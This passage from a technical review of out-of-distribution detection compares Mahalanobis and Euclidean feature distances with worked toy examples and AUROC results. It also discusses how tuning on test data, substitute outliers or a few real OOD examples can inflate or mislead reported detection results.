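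*MOOD* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the properties of materials, uses such a comparison to diagnose failures. A task counts as an encoder failure if a classifier fitted with OOD labels has an AUROC below 0.55. It counts as a detector failure if that classifier reaches at least 0.55 and beats the average of 15 detectors by at least 0.05. Only two tasks counted as detector failures, and neither did under a stricter definition of the gap. The diagnosis requires labelled OOD data, so it can guide research but can't be used to choose a distance for a new application.

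A better distance may also help little on hard OOD data. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), every supervised configuration had an FPR95 above 50%. Mahalanobis++ or its relative variant was the best of 21 detectors on six of eight networks, but its lead over the runner-up was small (2.1 points for a ResNet-50).

### Two OOD sets that need opposite rescalings

Suppose the ID embeddings are centred at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 3 along the first axis and 1 along the second. OOD set A lies at (6, 0) and set B at (0, 3). For comparison, a slightly unusual ID input lies at (3, 2).

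| Input | Squared Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| ID input at (3, 2) | 13 | 5 |
| Set A at (6, 0) | 36 | 4 |
| Set B at (0, 3) | 9 | 9 |

The Euclidean distance ranks A as more unusual than the ID input and B as less unusual. The Mahalanobis distance divides the first coordinate by 3, which reverses both rankings. If the ID data are Gaussian, the Euclidean distance has an AUROC of 0.95 on A and 0.65 on B, while the Mahalanobis distance has 0.86 on A and 0.99 on B. The ID data are the same in both cases, so they can't determine which distance to use.

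The experiments include both cases. For SSD's contrastive encoder, the directions with the most variance separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 the least, as with set B. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, 86% to 94% of the shift between ID and OOD data lay in the 10% of directions with the most variance, as with set A. In the same paper, shrinkage, which brings the Mahalanobis distance closer to the Euclidean one, improved AUROC in most settings, by up to 0.08.

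A detector with the same features and distance can also succeed on one kind of OOD data and fail on another. *Beyond the Class Subspace* applied the Mahalanobis distance to the features of its pretrained teacher network. Average FPR95 over eight benchmarks was 1.09% on OOD images from other domains and 81.21% on OOD images from the same domain as the ID data.

*Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang and Xiao, 2026) proves a general version of this result. Suppose one score ranks input y as more OOD-like than input x, and a second score does not. If x is the only ID input and y the only OOD input, the first score has an AUROC of 1 and the second at most 0.5. A new score can therefore match or beat an old one on every possible pair of datasets only if it keeps the old ranking, which leaves the AUROC unchanged. Any claim of improvement thus depends on an assumption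 about the OOD data. Such one-point datasets are artificial, however, and a score may still be better on all the data that a user is likely to meet.

### When moving closer to the ID data makes detection worse

Wang and Xiao also tested whether pulling each test embedding towards the ID classes before scoring it improves a detector. This should bring ID inputs closer to their class, but it moves OOD inputs too, and AUROC depends only on how the two groups' scores rank against each other. If an ID input's closeness score rises from 0.80 to 0.85 while an OOD input's rises from 0.75 to 0.90, the OOD input now wrongly scores higher than the ID input. The change in AUROC equals the share of ID–OOD pairs whose order the pull corrects minus the share whose order it makes wrong.

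In the experiment, each embedding moved in five small steps along the unit sphere towards its closest class, and the score was the greatest closeness it reached. Wang and Xiao chose this rule on ImageNet, with a separate set of photographs as OOD data, and applied it unchanged to three other ID datasets. AUROC was:

| ID data | Before the pull | After the pull |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, images not used to choose the rule | 0.718 | 0.729 |
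| CIFAR-10 | 0.894 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.843 | 0.838 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.881 | 0.875 |

The pull put more pairs in the wrong order than it corrected in all nine runs on the other datasets. The ranking got worse even though none of the 20,205 tracked embeddings changed its closest class, which is the class the detector compares each input with.

Small changes to a score affect AUROC through pairs with nearly equal scores. In a separate experiment that pushed embeddings slightly away from class centres, the closest 5% of pairs correctly predicted whether AUROC would rise or fall in 14 of 15 runs. The average over all pairs predicted the wrong direction on all three datasets to which Wang and Xiao transferred the method. Checking the closest pairs still requires OOD examples.

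### Default settings and criteria based on ID data

The simplest choice is to copy settings from an earlier paper, but those settings may come from tests on the same OOD data. Sehwag and colleagues say they avoid tuning SSD for each OOD dataset. However, they chose its single cluster and the last block of the network by comparing alternatives on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, a test that also provides one of their main results. This probably inflates that result only slightly, since they made just two coarse choices, but it still gives SSD an advantage over a method designed without using CIFAR-100.

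A copied constant can also fail because its meaning depends on the scale of the distances. An example is MahaVar's α, the weight on the variance of the squared distances. If another encoder or covariance estimate makes every distance twice as long, the squared distances grow fourfold and their variance sixteenfold, so α has to shrink to a quarter to keep the same ranking. Lee and Kang avoid the constant with

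$$S(h)=\log\min_c d_c(h)-\log\mathrm{Var}_c\bigl[d_c(h)\bigr],$$

where $d_c(h)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c. Doubling all distances subtracts log 4 from every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. This score beat Mahalanobis++ on 16 of 17 networks.

How well a distance's model fits held-out ID data is not a dependable guide to choosing a distance. Li and colleagues tested this with a Gaussian for each ImageNet class. As they moved the shared covariance from its estimated value towards the identity matrix, the fit to ID data got worse while detection steadily improved. In Müller and Hein's experiments, however, normalizing the embeddings improved both fit and detection.

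A one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows why. The ID data have mean 0, the OOD data have mean 2, and both have variance 1. The best model of the ID data is centred at 0, and distance from that centre gives an AUROC of 0.855. Moving the centre far to the left fits the ID data poorly but raises AUROC to 0.921, because larger values are then always farther from the centre. If the OOD mean were −2 instead, the same move would lower AUROC to 0.079. Distance from the ID mean performs slightly worse than the shifted centre when the OOD data lie to the right, but it works equally well when they lie to the left.

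Accuracy on the ID classes helps somewhat in choosing an encoder. Across 54 ImageNet models, Li and colleagues found that detection with the maximum softmax probability generally improved with accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, however, models with similar accuracy differed widely in how well they detected near-OOD data, partly because the pretraining data for some models included the OOD classes.

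For nearest neighbours, we can use the ID data to rule out values of k so small that one stray image determines the score, or so large that the neighbours must come from several classes, but this leaves many values to choose from. The best layer also depends on the OOD data. Averaging over layers and tokens helped RoBERTa recognize text from another source but hardly helped with held-out topics.

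### Substitute OOD data

Another approach is to tune the detector on data that stand in for the unknown inputs. Random noise is simple to generate, but it is often too easy to detect to be useful for tuning. In the SSD experiments on ImageNet, the encoders trained with and without labels both had an AUROC of 1.000 on Gaussian noise, so noise couldn't have helped to choose between them.

Selecting a method by its score on harder synthetic images can lead to the wrong choice. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, SSD scored 0.981 on computer-generated blobs and the supervised encoder scored 0.573. On photographs of textures, however, the supervised encoder scored 16 points higher than SSD.

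Known classes can serve as substitutes for unknown ones. The version that takes the least compute removes a class from the reference set and treats it as OOD without retraining the encoder. When *Decodable but Not Detectable* did this for classes and groups of classes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances had an AUROC between 0.81 and 1.00. These results are too optimistic for a new class, because the encoder has already learned to separate the removed class from the others. Retraining the encoder without the class fixes this but takes much more compute. After retraining, the two distances differed by at most 1.3 points on the four held-out document classes, so the choice between them hardly mattered. These tests help in choosing a near-OOD detector but provide little information about far-OOD data.

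Outlier exposure uses substitute data to train the network itself, adding a loss that pushes the classifier towards equal probabilities for all classes on a large outside dataset. *AP-OOD* (2026) explains that this dataset has to be broad because designers can rarely find examples that represent the OOD data they will meet. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure, using photographs of other objects as the outside data. Detection improved on most datasets with new classes but not on handwritten digits. Accuracy on unfamiliar versions of the known classes, such as blurred images, fell by more than 10%.

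They also trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, plus an "OOD" class of cups and skyscrapers. It classified bottles and cans as OOD, since they resemble cups, but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice. The choice of substitute OOD examples can therefore leak information about the test set, even if the substitutes and the test set share no images. A method tuned on cups will rank higher on a benchmark with bottles than on one with mice.

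More flexible tuning carries a greater risk of inflating results. In Lee and Kang's experiments, tuning one constant on a separate validation dataset did not inflate AUROC, but tuning it on images from the test dataset inflated AUROC by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. Published variants of the Mahalanobis distance often differ by about a point, so inflation of this size can change their ranking. Wang and Xiao's results show that a rule chosen on a separate validation dataset also may not work with other ID data.

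### Combining scores

If two scores fail on different OOD data, a detector can flag an input when either score is high. This causes more false alarms. If the scores are independent and each flags 5% of ID inputs, together they flag 9.75%, so both thresholds have to be raised to keep the total at 5%.

Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis distance to the maximum softmax probability, after matching their scales and signs. The sum improved detection for some models on textures but had no clear advantage on two other OOD datasets. ViM, an established method that also combines features with class scores, didn't consistently beat simpler methods either. No combination helps when the encoder gives ID and OOD inputs the same embedding, because the class probabilities are computed from that embedding.

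Learned weights are another possible source of leakage. Lee and Kang fitted a linear combination of 13 quantities, most of them derived from the distances to the classes. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 0.852 on new images from the OOD dataset used for fitting, but 0.804 on an OOD dataset left out of fitting. Their score without fitted constants had an AUROC of 0.808. With only the first figure reported, the combination would appear more than four points better than this score, although it is slightly worse on OOD data not used for fitting.

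### A few real OOD examples

Sometimes a designer does have a few OOD examples, such as faults that a factory has seen before. Sehwag and colleagues extend SSD to this case by subtracting the distance to the OOD examples from the distance to the ID data:

$$s(h)=(h-\mu_{\text{in}})^\top\Sigma_{\text{in}}^{-1}(h-\mu_{\text{in}})-(h-\mu_{\text{ood}})^\top\Sigma_{\text{ood}}^{-1}(h-\mu_{\text{ood}}).$$

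A high score means the input is far from the ID data and close to the known OOD examples. If both groups are Gaussian, the score ranks inputs the same way as the likelihood ratio $p(h\mid\text{OOD})/p(h\mid\text{ID})$, because the logarithm of that ratio is half the score plus a constant. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik defend likelihood ratios as a principled approach to detection. Li and colleagues also consider this ratio the right target, but its numerator requires a model of the OOD data.

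Sehwag and colleagues use one or five images from each OOD class, which for CIFAR-10 means 10 or 50 images. They make up to ten altered copies of each image and estimate the OOD covariance with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, since the embedding has far more dimensions than there are examples. AUROC, averaged over 25 random choices of examples, was:

| ID data | OOD data | No OOD examples | One per class | Five per class |
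|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.906 | 0.917 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.783 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 0.829 | 0.968 | 0.942 |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.948 | 0.901 | 0.900 |
| STL-10 | Places365 | 0.883 | 0.954 | 0.956 |

On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, most of the gain came from shrinkage, which alone raised AUROC to 0.771. With 1,000 OOD images, AUROC reached 0.894. Over all 18 pairs with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or STL-10 as ID data, the average gain was 3.4 points with one example per class and 4.1 with five, although the paper's text gives 1.6 and 2.1. The examples can also make detection worse, as they did on STL-10 against CIFAR-100, probably because a few images represent 100 varied classes poorly, so subtracting the second distance adds error to a score that already worked well.

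The two-dimensional example shows a more serious risk. Suppose the designer has examples of set A and models them with the same covariance as the ID data. The ID input at (3, 2) then scores 5 − 5 = 0 and set A scores 4 − 0 = 4, so the detector ranks them correctly. But set B, which the Mahalanobis distance alone detected almost perfectly, scores 9 − 13 = −4, the same as the centre of the ID data.

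Sehwag and colleagues took their examples from the same OOD dataset they tested on, so their results measure how well the detector finds more of a known kind of OOD input. They nevertheless list the five-shot version in a table of detectors that use "only unlabeled training data". It ranks first, averaging 0.925 over four dataset pairs, compared with 0.887 for SSD without OOD examples. To find out whether a few examples help with unfamiliar kinds of OOD input, researchers would have to take the examples from one OOD dataset and test the detector on another.
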